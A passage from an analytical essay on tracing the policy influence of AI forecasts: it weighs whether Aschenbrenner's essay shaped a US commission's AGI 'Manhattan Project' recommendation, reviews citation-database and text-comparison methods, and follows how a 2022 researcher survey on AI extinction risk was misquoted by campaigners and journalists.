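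The hearing shows that at least one commissioner already wanted to dominate China in AI four months before the essay, but not how that aim became a government AGI programme. Helberg's opening statement gave more attention to TikTok, which he wanted sold or banned, and to the risks of Chinese hardware and software in the United States. The move to an AGI programme came between February and October 11, the date to which the report is current. In that period the essay was published and Kuiken, who isn't among the commissioners listed in February, joined the commission.

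The commission held five other hearings that year, on subjects such as consumer products and China's stockpiling, and none has AGI in its title. It also received classified briefings and may have put some of what it learned into a classified annex. The briefing topics it listed publicly don't include AI, but these were only examples, so it could have received secret intelligence about a Chinese AGI project. Kuiken's advice not to wait for the intelligence agencies would be odd, though, if they had already supplied that intelligence.

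### Manhattan Projects before and after the essay

People were comparing AI to the Manhattan Project well before June 2024. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a New York Times reporter in 2019 that his company aspired to an effort on the scale of the bomb project. In May 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond called in Politico for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. Anyone in Washington could have used the comparison to describe a large and urgent government programme, so its use doesn't show that Aschenbrenner was the source.

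Donald Trump's allies were also using the comparison. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that some of them had drafted an executive order on AI that would cut regulation and launch a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology. The report came six weeks after the essay, so the essay could in principle have influenced the draft too. But the order proposed several military projects rather than one project to build AGI, and Trump's supporters had reasons to want more defence technology and less regulation whatever they thought about timelines. The commission could also have taken the comparison from the draft.

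Ivanka Trump recommended the essay in a post that September, while the commission was still working on its report. But she wasn't a commissioner and held no government office, and there's no sign that she discussed the essay with any commissioner.

The best evidence for the influence of Aschenbrenner's essay is its combination of ideas. Many people wanted to beat China in AI, and several had mentioned the Manhattan Project. But in mid-2024, few were publicly discussing a single federal project to reach AGI before China, and Aschenbrenner was the best known of them. He presented the project mainly as a prediction, but he clearly thought the government would have to step in, so a reader could easily have turned the prediction into advice.

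The comparison became more common after the recommendation. Chris Wright, Trump's energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 while visiting Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which grew out of the original project (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The Energy Department inherited its laboratories from the bomb programme, so its secretary could easily have drawn the parallel without the influence of an essay or a commission.

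In November 2025, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort that the order compares to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The department is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, train AI models and use AI agents to speed up scientific discovery. The commission had wanted a programme to build AGI, but the order does not set that goal.

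The sums were also much smaller than those in *Situational Awareness*. An executive order can't appropriate money, and the department's first announced investments in the mission, in December 2025, came to a little over $320 million. Aschenbrenner had imagined a few hundred top researchers moving to a secure site and a computing cluster costing a trillion dollars, about 3,000 times as much. Companies were planning far larger data centres with private money, which fits his forecast of spending better than his forecast of a government takeover. He expected the government project by 2027 or 2028, so it's too early to call that prediction wrong, but the Genesis Mission isn't much evidence that it was right or that the government was following his plan.

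Gibbons, writing on the national security site War on the Rocks in September 2026, thinks that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. She identifies three neglected parts of the analogy: who gives the orders, how safety works in the two fields, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and she sees a useful parallel with the heads of AI companies, whose decisions could eventually harm millions of people. But the harm from AI would come later and through other people, after a company had released a model that criminals or terrorists could use, and the nuclear field has no equivalent to releasing such a capability to the public.

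Ball had made a related objection in 2024, arguing that a Manhattan Project for electricity would make little sense even though every modern military depends on electricity and computers. If AGI is a similarly general technology, a secret programme is a strange way to acquire it. Both objections are persuasive as criticisms of the analogy, but Gibbons's claim that the analogy is influencing policy is harder to establish. She cites the commission's recommendation and Wright's remark, which show officials using nuclear language. To show that the language changed a decision, she would need a case where officials chose a programme, budget or rule that they would have rejected if it had been described differently.

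USCC's research paper *Two Loops* (March 2026) repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a glossary, but its argument is about the use of AI in industry. It argues that Chinese companies are using open AI models throughout industry and collecting data as they do so, which could give China an advantage even if American controls on computing power succeed. In Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, by contrast, computing power largely decides who wins the race. One paper isn't enough to show what all 12 commissioners think, but it is some evidence that they did not lastingly adopt Aschenbrenner's view.

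### How much the evidence moves the odds

The method from the ministry example can give a rough idea of scale, again using guesses. The starting odds are 1 to 3 that the essay made a difference to the recommendation. The combination of AGI, a federal project and a race with China was unusual, so the assumed chance of finding it is 0.9 if the essay mattered and 0.3 if it didn't, which brings the odds to even. The assumed chance of finding no citation is 0.8 if the essay mattered and 0.98 if it didn't, because a commissioner could easily have used the essay without adding it to the notes of a chapter that doesn't discuss AGI. The missing citation therefore lowers the odds only to about 0.8 to 1.

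The recommendation's omission of a date, security for the companies and the control problem matters more. If a commission influenced by the essay would leave out all three with a probability of 0.4, and an uninfluenced one with a probability of 0.8, the odds of influence fall to about 0.4 to 1, or 29%. Someone who thinks the combination of ideas was already common in Washington, and gives it a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 3, ends up at 17%. The probabilities of omission have to take account of the missing citation, since a recommendation with no supporting argument was always likely to omit most of what was in the essay.

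On this evidence, the essay probably wasn't essential to the recommendation, though it could well have been. There is better evidence for the broader claim that AI companies' talk of AGI influenced the commission, because Kuiken gave the direction of the industry as a reason. If Kuiken sent the essay to his colleagues in the summer of 2024 with a note proposing the programme, that message would be strong enough evidence that the essay was essential to outweigh everything in the table. A draft of the recommendation from before June 4, when the essay appeared, would be equally strong evidence that it wasn't.

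| Evidence | Test | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| The essay came out four months before the report's cut-off date | Hoop test, passed | None in particular; the essay remains possible |
| Both documents involve a federal AGI project to beat China | Straw in the wind, fairly strong | The essay, or people with the same ideas |
| The notes on AI don't cite Aschenbrenner | Smoking gun, not found | Other sources, slightly |
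| The recommendation has no date, no security measures and nothing on control | Hoop test for the claim that the commission adopted his whole argument, failed | Older aims, or selective borrowing from the essay |
| Kuiken says he proposed the idea and gives possible Chinese surprises as his reason | Smoking gun for his role; straw in the wind for his motive | Rivalry with China |
| Kuiken says everyone is heading towards AGI | Straw in the wind | The AI companies as a common cause |
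| Helberg called for technological dominance in February 2024 | Straw in the wind | Older aims |
| Altman and Hammond used the comparison before the essay | Weakens the comparison as a clue | Any source familiar with the comparison |
| Trump's allies drafted an order for "Manhattan Projects" | Straw in the wind | Older aims of the American right |
| Ivanka Trump recommended the essay | Straw in the wind, very weak | None; it shows exposure outside the commission |
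| Wright and the Genesis Mission used the comparison later | No test of the recommendation's origin | The Energy Department's own history |
| The commission's 2026 paper stresses industrial data | Straw in the wind | No lasting change of belief due to the essay |

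## Citation counts and shared wording in policy documents

Searching policy documents from ministries, parliaments and think tanks around the world requires a database. The largest is Overton, which launched in 2019 and held about 17.5 million documents by June 2025, according to *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Researchers use it to count policy citations, meaning references to a study or report in a document from a government, an international body or a think tank.

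### How Overton finds a citation

Overton's software crawls the websites of organisations on a curated list and collects what they publish. The company defines a policy document broadly. Szomszor and Adie (2022), in *Overton*, mention white papers, clinical guidelines, parliamentary transcripts and legal documents. (Adie works for the company.)

Many of these documents have no bibliography, so the software looks for references anywhere in the text. Overton's *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?* describes the steps. The software splits each document into chunks, usually paragraphs, and scores every chunk for signs of a reference, such as italics, authors' names, journal titles or "et al." It extracts the title, source and year from chunks that score above a threshold, then searches for them in Crossref, a registry of scholarly works and their permanent identifiers (DOIs),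 and among Overton's own documents. It accepts only results that are similar enough to the original paragraph.

Stricter thresholds mean fewer false matches but more missed references, and Overton prefers to miss some. The company aims for at least 98% of its matches to be correct and for its software to find at least 80% of references to scholarly work. By the company's own figures, the software finds 95% or more of references to journal articles cited in English for most sources.

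### What the large studies found

Policy documents cite only a small share of research papers. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, checked 18,343,140 papers published between 2010 and 2019 against the documents Overton held in June 2020. They found at least one citation for 3.9% of the papers overall, 12.3% of those in the social sciences and humanities, and 0.93% of those in mathematics and computer science. Citations also take years to build up. Policy documents had cited 6.5% of the papers from 2010 and 0.8% of those from 2019, so a low count for a forecast published last year is weak evidence that it lacks influence.

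Even research meant for governments often goes uncited in policy documents. In *The influence of public policy and administration expertise on policy*, Haunschild, Williams and Bornmann (2025) examined 43,413 papers from public policy and administration journals and found that about 30% had been cited.

Whether policy documents cite a paper depends on its authors' record as well as its subject. In *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025) studied 230,737 papers cited between 2015 and 2023 by intergovernmental organisations such as the World Health Organization. These bodies directly cited 0.71% of all papers published since 2015. A paper's chance of being cited rose above 10% if one of its authors already had eight or more papers with policy citations.

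Asatani and colleagues tested whether the climate modellers cited most in policy documents were cited so often simply because of their subjects. They paired each of 2,450 papers by these modellers with a paper by someone else on nearly the same subject. Policy documents cited 50.1% of the first group and 28.1% of the second. The gap is large enough to suggest that being known to policymakers helps, though the pairing doesn't rule out a difference in quality. Some of the modellers may also have been citing themselves, since 97 of the 258 had helped write reports for the UN's climate panel.

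This makes a citation of an AI forecast harder to interpret. An official may cite a forecaster they already know and have talked to, and those conversations may have influenced the official more than the document did. The problem may be smaller in AI than in climate science, because policy citations in AI are less concentrated among a few scientists. In data science and AI, 3.5% of cited scientists account for 30% of policy-cited papers, while in climate modelling 0.62% do.

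Cabral and Salles-Filho (2024), in *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development*, found that the research cited in AI policy documents comes mostly from high-impact journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. None of the four main forecasts appeared in either journal. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, collected nearly 10,000 AI policy documents and over 1.6 million links to research articles. They found that research often reaches policymakers indirectly, mainly through intergovernmental organisations.

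A forecast could travel the same way, from a think-tank report to an international body's guidelines and then into a national plan. But a chain of citations is hardly evidence of influence if nearly every paper has one. Asatani and colleagues could connect 93.3% of papers published since 2015 to an intergovernmental document by some chain, and 71.2% of information science papers within three steps.

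There is some evidence that direct citations reflect influence. Szomszor and Adie compared Overton's counts with the policy influence that British researchers had reported to their funders for 67,702 projects. The correlation was 0.42, so the counts account for about 18% of the variation in reported influence. The correlation ranged from 0.22 for projects funded by the environmental research council to 0.66 for those funded by the engineering and physical sciences council. Reported influence is a poor measure, since researchers have an incentive to impress their funders. Haunschild and colleagues also point out that you can't tell from a citation whether officials used the research or cited it symbolically, as "window dressing".

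### Why AI forecasts are hard to count

These large studies don't include citation counts for any of the four forecasts. Fang and colleagues studied papers published through 2019, before Cotra's report. Asatani and colleagues studied citations made through 2023, before *Situational Awareness* and AI 2027. Murat and colleagues' data are recent enough, but they group references by the type of citing document rather than by the work cited. Counting citations of a forecast would require a search designed for that forecast, and the form of most forecasts makes such a search difficult.

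Cotra shared her report as a draft, while Aschenbrenner and the AI 2027 team published on their own websites. Overton can't match works like these through Crossref unless someone has registered them there. It can match an unregistered report if it has indexed it as a policy document, and Overton's *Find policy to policy citations* covers that kind of search. Overton can therefore count citations of AI 2027 this way only if it lists the AI Futures Project as a source. Citations of the surveys by Grace and colleagues are the easiest to count because the surveys appeared as research papers, but Overton can't count them this way when an official cites a newspaper's account instead of the paper.

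Governments also cite little research of any kind. Murat and colleagues found at least one scholarly reference in 4.7% of government documents, 20.9% of those from intergovernmental organisations and 31.0% of those from think tanks. Think tanks publish only 6% of the documents in Overton but, on these figures, about a quarter of those that cite research. A forecast could therefore collect hundreds of policy citations even if no civil servant had read it.

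When governments cite other policy documents, they mostly cite those produced by governments. *Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources* (Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger, 2026) analysed 1.2 million government documents with at least one reference. Of the references to policy sources, 80% were to government agencies, 11% to intergovernmental organisations and 9% to think tanks and others. Haunschild and colleagues describe a similar pattern in official appraisals of Brexit, where public servants tended to cite government sources and think-tank researchers to cite think tanks.

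Officials may also use a source without citing it. Ministerial notes are short, and Haunschild and colleagues suggest that writers may omit references to keep the notes readable or because convention requires it.

A missing citation is therefore even weaker evidence against influence than the missing email in the ministry example. If an influenced government document has a 20% chance of citing the forecast, and Overton has a 50% chance of detecting a reference to a website (both guesses), finding no citation lowers the probability of influence only from 25% to 23%.

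### The reach of catastrophic-risk research

Another approach is to measure the academic field around the forecasts. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for the phrases "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk". The second usually means a risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. The search, in July 2024, returned 3,437 documents, which they grouped by shared references. They kept 1,105 after removing both documents with few links to the rest and groups on other subjects, such as one in which "existential risk" referred to an illness.

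The field is small, but it grew from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, though these counts include some irrelevant documents. AI was the most common subject, followed closely by climate change. Authors in the United States and Britain contributed around 60% of the publications, and many of the most prolific authors worked at four institutes. Jehn and colleagues also found that researchers in other fields often mention these risks only as a point for discussion, and they recommend more links with neighbouring disciplines, including policy research.

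Jehn and colleagues counted scholarship but not governments' use of it, so their review can't show whether the field influenced policy. But with so few papers, academic journals are unlikely to be the main way officials heard about catastrophic risks from AI. Books may have done more to inform them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has more citations than his 2002 paper that introduced the term "existential risk". The search would also have missed any forecast that didn't use either phrase or wasn't in the catalogue.

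### Comparing texts

Text comparison can detect unacknowledged borrowing. The simplest method is to search policy documents for wording peculiar to a forecast. "OpenBrain", the fictional company in AI 2027, is a good search term because hardly anyone would come up with it independently, but "AI race" is a bad one because the phrase is already common. Officials tend to edit out jargon, though, so not finding such wording is weak evidence against influence.

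Public consultations on draft rules allow a stricter comparison, because a researcher has the draft, the submissions and the final text. The researcher can cut a submission into overlapping runs of, say, six words and list those that appear in the final text but not in the draft. Wording found in no other submission probably came from that one. If several submissions contain it, the groups may have copied one another or quoted the same existing law.

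The European Union's AI Act would suit this method. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) summarises a study by Bakiner of 302 responses to the draft Act. Bakiner found that different groups framed their concerns about AI differently and disagreed with lawmakers about how AI's characteristics should inform regulation. A researcher could compare the same responses with the final Act. But the draft dates from 2021, so the responses can't be used to test the influence of *Situational Awareness* or AI 2027.

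Matching runs of words misses paraphrase. A common remedy is cosine similarity, which turns each text into a list of word weights, usually giving rare words more weight, and measures how closely the two lists match. If a and b are the weights of the same word in the two texts, and Σ means adding up over all words:

similarity = Σ(a × b) / (√Σa² × √Σb²)

The result is 0 if the texts have no words in common and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Suppose the only words compared are "race", "China" and "compute", with weights of 2, 1 and 0 in a forecast and 1, 1 and 1 in a speech. The similarity is 3 ÷ (√5 × √3), or about 0.77. To interpret that number, the researcher has to compare it with the speech's similarity to other documents about AI from the same months, since they all use much the same vocabulary.

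Language models can code documents by meaning. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, built a tool that scores AI policies on five aims, including national security and antitrust, using a scoring guide they developed with experts. They compared its scores with those of commercial language models. They warn that such models' outputs vary with the prompt and the model, and that the value judgements behind those outputs are rarely visible. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, piloted a way of sorting more than 950 AI governance documents by the risks, sectors and other subjects they cover.

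Neither project was designed to trace forecasts, but a researcher could adapt the approach to check whether official documents began giving dates for AGI after a particular forecast appeared. People should first label a sample by hand, and the researcher should use the same model and prompt throughout. The model's training data may include the forecast and articles about its influence, so asking the model what a passage contains is safer than asking where the idea came from.

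Discourse analysis also works from texts, but it describes how they frame a subject. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three manifestos: one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction; one by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster progress; and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms. They looked at each text's vision of the future, social values, view of technology and beliefs about how much control people have over it. They argue that stories like these narrow the policies governments consider. That may be right, but a manifesto shows only what its writers want governments to believe, not whether any government did.

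This kind of work still helps rule out bad evidence. Oldenburg and Papyshev also describe a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. The same theme in a 2025 strategy is therefore not evidence that its drafters had read AI 2027.

### A search for *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" is hard to search for by title because the title is a common phrase. Pilots and soldiers use it to mean knowing what is happening around them, and AI researchers use it to mean a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. It is also the name of Aschenbrenner's investment firm. Overton lets users search for exact phrases and named people, so the following search can be run there or in any similar database.

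| Search term | Purpose | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|
| "Leopold Aschenbrenner" | Finds references by name | Includes his earlier economics research and his investment firm; misses misspellings |
| The essay's web address | Finds links | Misses addresses hidden behind linked text |
| "Situational Awareness" together with "AGI" or "superintelligence" | Finds references by title | Includes research on models' knowledge of their own circumstances |
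| "Unhobbling", "drop-in remote worker" or "trillion-dollar cluster" | Finds borrowed wording | Includes wording picked up from other people in the industry |
| "Artificial general intelligence" | Comparison: general interest in AGI | Rises after every major model release |
| "Manhattan Project" together with "AI" | Comparison: an analogy older than the essay | Includes histories of the atomic bomb |

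The essay appeared on June 4, 2024. A reasonable search would cover the 30 months from that date and the 30 months before it. Any hits in the earlier period show how often the borrowed phrases appeared independently of the essay.

Raw counts would be misleading, because interest in AGI was growing anyway and the database covers some years better than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the borrowed phrases appear in 2 documents before the essay and 40 after it, a twentyfold rise. If "artificial general intelligence" appears in 500 documents before the essay and 4,000 after it, the share of AGI documents containing the phrases rises only two and a half times, from 0.4% to 1%.

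Someone then has to read every hit. They should merge translations and reprints, and count a hearing transcript and a report quoting it as one piece of evidence. For each remaining document, they should record who published it, whether it came before the decision in question, and what it took from the essay. A ministry's options paper that cites the essay's date for AGI is a much better lead than a think-tank report that mentions the essay in passing.

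To estimate how many documents the search misses, the researcher can test it on official documents that are known, from hearings or news reports, to mention the essay. If the search finds six out of ten, the true number may be around 1.7 times the count. But ten is a small sample, and documents that made the news are probably easier to find than most. The correction also applies only to published documents, and an adviser who wanted a minister to read the essay would probably have emailed it.

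## How survey estimates of catastrophe entered political speech

A number is easier to trace through speeches than an idea, because people who repeat a number often copy each other's mistakes. One of the most widely repeated statistics about AI risk is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction. It comes from one question, answered by 162 people, in AI Impacts' 2022 survey.

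### What the surveys asked

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the group contacted about 4,271 people in the summer of 2022. All had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. For the 2023 round, the group reached researchers who had published at six venues through 18,459 working email addresses, and 15% responded.

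Both surveys had a general question about the long run. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, then divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

One of the narrower questions was "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction or ..." Another version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023 the team added a version of the AI advances question that ended with "within the next 100 years". The team assigned the versions at random, and no respondent saw more than one.

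| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ("extremely bad") | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| General ("extremely bad") | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | under 50% |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 50% |
| Inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
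| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The median is the middle answer, and the mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. The last column shows the share of people who answered 10% or more, so an answer of 10% counts the same as one of 90%. "Half gave at least 10%" therefore means roughly that the median was 10%, which was true only for the control question. In 2023, 47% of respondents gave at least 10% for AI advances, and 51% did for loss of control. That four-point difference was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%, presumably because people prefer round numbers and few answer 7%.

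The results for the two questions are also inconsistent. People gave higher answers when the question mentioned losing control of AI, but that is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. AI Impacts suggested that the inconsistency could be due to chance, since different people answered each question, or to the common tendency to find a specific story more believable than a vague one. Chance looks less likely after the 2023 survey, in which the two means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the gap that chance alone would typically produce (the standard error). The version that became famous was the one that mentions control, which probably raises people's answers.

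### From 162 people to half the field

The claim was already circulating in late 2022, according to Sundin's fact-check, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*. Its first prominent use was in "The AI Dilemma", a talk that Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave in San Francisco in March 2023. They run the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, and were already well known for the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. In the Center for Humane Technology's transcript, *The Ai Dilemma*, the number comes in the opening minute, just after an imagined phone call from Robert Oppenheimer about the Manhattan Project.

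Harris returned to the survey later and said it had surprised him. In The Singju Post's transcript, he asked the audience whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it thought there was a 10% chance it would go down with everyone on board. In the Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt counted three mentions of the survey in the talk. Harris also used it on his podcast, on NBC and in a New York Times essay with Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

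| Version | Who answered, as told | Subject, as told | What the figure measured, and what changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey question, 2022 | 162 authors from two conferences | Extinction or severe disempowerment through inability to control AI | 81 people gave 10% or more |
| Harris, "The AI Dilemma" | "AI researchers" | Extinction through inability to control AI | Half give 10% or more; the sample becomes the whole field and disempowerment disappears |
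| Raskin on NBC | AI researchers | An "extremely bad outcome like human extinction" | "Nearly half" give 10% or more; this is the general question |
| Harari, Harris and Raskin, New York Times | "Over 700 top academics and researchers" | Extinction from future AI systems | Half give 10% or more; everyone who took the survey replaces those who answered the question |
| The physicist Max Tegmark, Time | AI researchers | AI causing human extinction | Half give 10% or more; the condition about control disappears |
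| BroBible headline | AI researchers | Whether AI could cause extinction | Half believe it; the 10% disappears |

Raskin's wording on NBC, as the forum post *Video Link* records it, was the most accurate because it matches the 48% of 559 people who answered the general question. He then repeated the plane analogy, putting the share of worried engineers back at 50%.

Harari and Tegmark apply the "half" figure to AI in general. The median answer to the 2022 question about AI in general was 5%, so fewer than half of respondents can have given 10% or more. BroBible's headline, *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers*, understates the share who thought an extremely bad outcome was at least possible. That share was about three-quarters, since only a quarter of respondents to the general question gave such an outcome no chance.

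Careful writers also misstate the threshold. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes roughly 40% of respondents as giving catastrophe "more than" a 10% chance, and in one passage Grace and colleagues use the same phrase for their 2023 results. That wording can't be right for the control question, where the median was exactly 10%, so no more than half of respondents could have been above it.

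### Criticisms of the survey

Sundin calculated a 4% response rate for the control question by dividing its 162 answers by the 4,271 people contacted, which counts people who never saw the question as having refused to answer it. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, reports in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that in 2023 an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Weiss-Blatt also relayed a fair criticism from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, that "half of AI researchers" meant only 81 people. With 162 answers, sampling error alone is about eight percentage points either way. But in 2023 the team put the same question to a new and larger group, and 51% of the 661 people who answered gave a probability of 10% or more. Weiss-Blatt also suggested it was no coincidence that no journal had published the survey. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published both rounds in October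 2025.

Selection bias is a harder problem, since 85% of the people contacted in 2023 didn't take part. Grace's team kept the invitation vague, describing the subject as "the future of AI progress", and offered $50 so that the sample would be less skewed towards enthusiasts. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given the subject little or no thought, the median estimate of the risk was still 5%.

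This is good evidence that AI safety enthusiasts didn't create the 5% median. It is weaker support for the campaigners' number, because a modest bias could turn 51% into 45%, making "half of researchers" false without changing the median of the broader questions. It also doesn't account for people who refuse on principle. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part because he objected to the survey's framing of its questions. Grace knows of a few such cases. Two of the 12 non-respondents who explained themselves in 2024 mentioned worries about the consequences of this kind of research, but 12 people are too few to support an estimate.

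Selection can greatly affect survey estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who had chosen to attend a talk at Harvard, using a slightly altered version of the AI-advances question. Their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among researchers.

The most serious criticism is that the answers depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude after they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would probably write 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that as far as she knows nobody has repeated the result. She adds that researchers who have thought more about the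 subject give similar or somewhat higher answers. Her replies are reasonable, but they support the view that researchers are seriously worried more than they support any particular percentage.

The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions leave unclear what the imagined AI can do and when it would exist. Grace's team added "disempowerment" to cover futures in which people survive but no longer matter, and she concedes in the FAQ that she doesn't know how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, though some evidence suggests it's a small part. By her account, then, it can mislead to shorten the result to a "risk of extinction", as Harris and Tegmark did.

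Weiss-Blatt also criticised the survey's funding, much of which came from organisations worried about AI risk. Grace answers that such funding is easy to get and that a lot of it went to respondents. A better answer is that AI Impacts published the anonymised data, which Weiss-Blatt used in her own criticism.

Sundin objected to the plane comparison, writing that asking researchers about superintelligence was like asking the Wright brothers how safe a jumbo jet would be. By September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) was using a version that partly answers this objection. In it, Boeing's head of safety sees a one-in-ten chance that the *next* generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe.

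### Newer surveys

Grace's team ran another survey in 2024, but had not released the results when she wrote the FAQ. In the newest survey of AI researchers, which Sandle (2026) reported that November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, only 35% told Grace's team that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% said faster progress would. Opinion may well have moved, but the questions are too different to tell how far.

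*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the newest study to report probabilities from an expert panel. It surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer, see the group's answers and may revise their own. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 risks. Catastrophe here means something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. A speaker who summarized the finding as "experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2030" would be literally correct, but most of the audience would imagine something far worse than the panel meant.

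Researchers at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives the team's answer in its subtitle, "Our survey suggests not". This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts survey, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation, which 86% of Grace's respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. Politicians can therefore give opposite impressions of how much researchers worry about extinction by accurately quoting one survey or the other.

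### What politicians quoted

Harris brought the statistic closest to government. President Biden met him and other AI experts in San Francisco in June 2023, and that September Chuck Schumer invited him to the first of the Senate's private AI forums. Harris had been using the statistic for months, so he may well have mentioned it. The meetings pass only a hoop test for exposure, since they show that officials could have heard the statistic from him but not that they did.

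In public statements, politicians have drawn more visibly on sources other than surveys. On May 30, 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that calls for making the risk a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no probability, so people who think the risk is 1% and people who think it is 50% could both sign it, and a politician can quote it without defending a figure. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out in her State of the Union address that September, then proposed an international panel on AI like the one on climate. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in a speech in October, then told people not to lose sleep over the risk.

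Sunak announced his AI safety summit on June 7, eight days after the statement, so the statement could have influenced his decision. But on May 24 he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all of whom signed the statement, so they are a plausible common cause of the statement and the summit. By October the summit was a week away, and quoting the statement could only help justify a decision already made.

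The other probabilities in political debate are personal estimates. They range from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99% to Yann LeCun's view that the risk is effectively zero. In September 2026, Axios reported the estimates of several prominent people, including Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade. Hubinger's figure differs from the survey's 10%, though the two are easy to confuse. His is one person's probability for a fixed period, while half of one group of survey respondents gave at least 10% on a question with no deadline.

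BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), a Reuters story from the same week, linked lawmakers' calls for regulation to warnings by two Anthropic researchers. Polls of voters are more useful to someone seeking election than surveys of conference authors. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a pause in AI development and a ban on superintelligence that autumn, the survey Common Dreams reported alongside their plan was a poll in which more than two-thirds of voters agreed with the plan.

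The estimate from the 2022 survey can therefore be traced through campaigners and newspapers to meetings with politicians, but not yet to a bill, a hearing transcript or a campaign speech. It may well appear in some of them, and the copying errors would help a researcher find how it got there. A senator who refers to "700 top academics" almost certainly got the figure from the New York Times essay or from someone who had read it, while one who mentions both extinction and disempowerment has probably looked at the survey.

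### Whether the number changed anyone's mind

Harris's remark that the statistic surprised him comes closest to testimony that it changed a belief. It deserves some weight because his earlier campaign was about social media, not extinction. But speakers often describe their best statistic as a surprise, and Harris had spent years warning about technology and didn't need a survey to start warning about AI. The statistic probably affected the way he made his case more than his decision to make it.

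The change in the survey's results offers a better test of whether people relied on it. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Anyone who based their position on that result should have become a little less worried when the new figures came out in January 2024, or at least explained why not. Someone using the survey symbolically would have switched to the control question, where the figure was still about half.

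Grace makes a more modest case for the survey's importance. She writes that people used to say nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and that the answers show this was false. If the survey influenced politics in this way, it did so by making the subject respectable, and a figure of 38% would have had nearly the same effect as 51%.

A politician who accepts an estimate of the risk of catastrophe still has to decide how much risk is too much. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports on a 2026 survey of American national security practitioners. Of those surveyed, 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe was already at or above their own threshold for acceptable risk in pushing to keep the American lead in AI. One respondent still expected safety to remain secondary to rapid development.

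## What officials say about AI 2027 and what interviews can show

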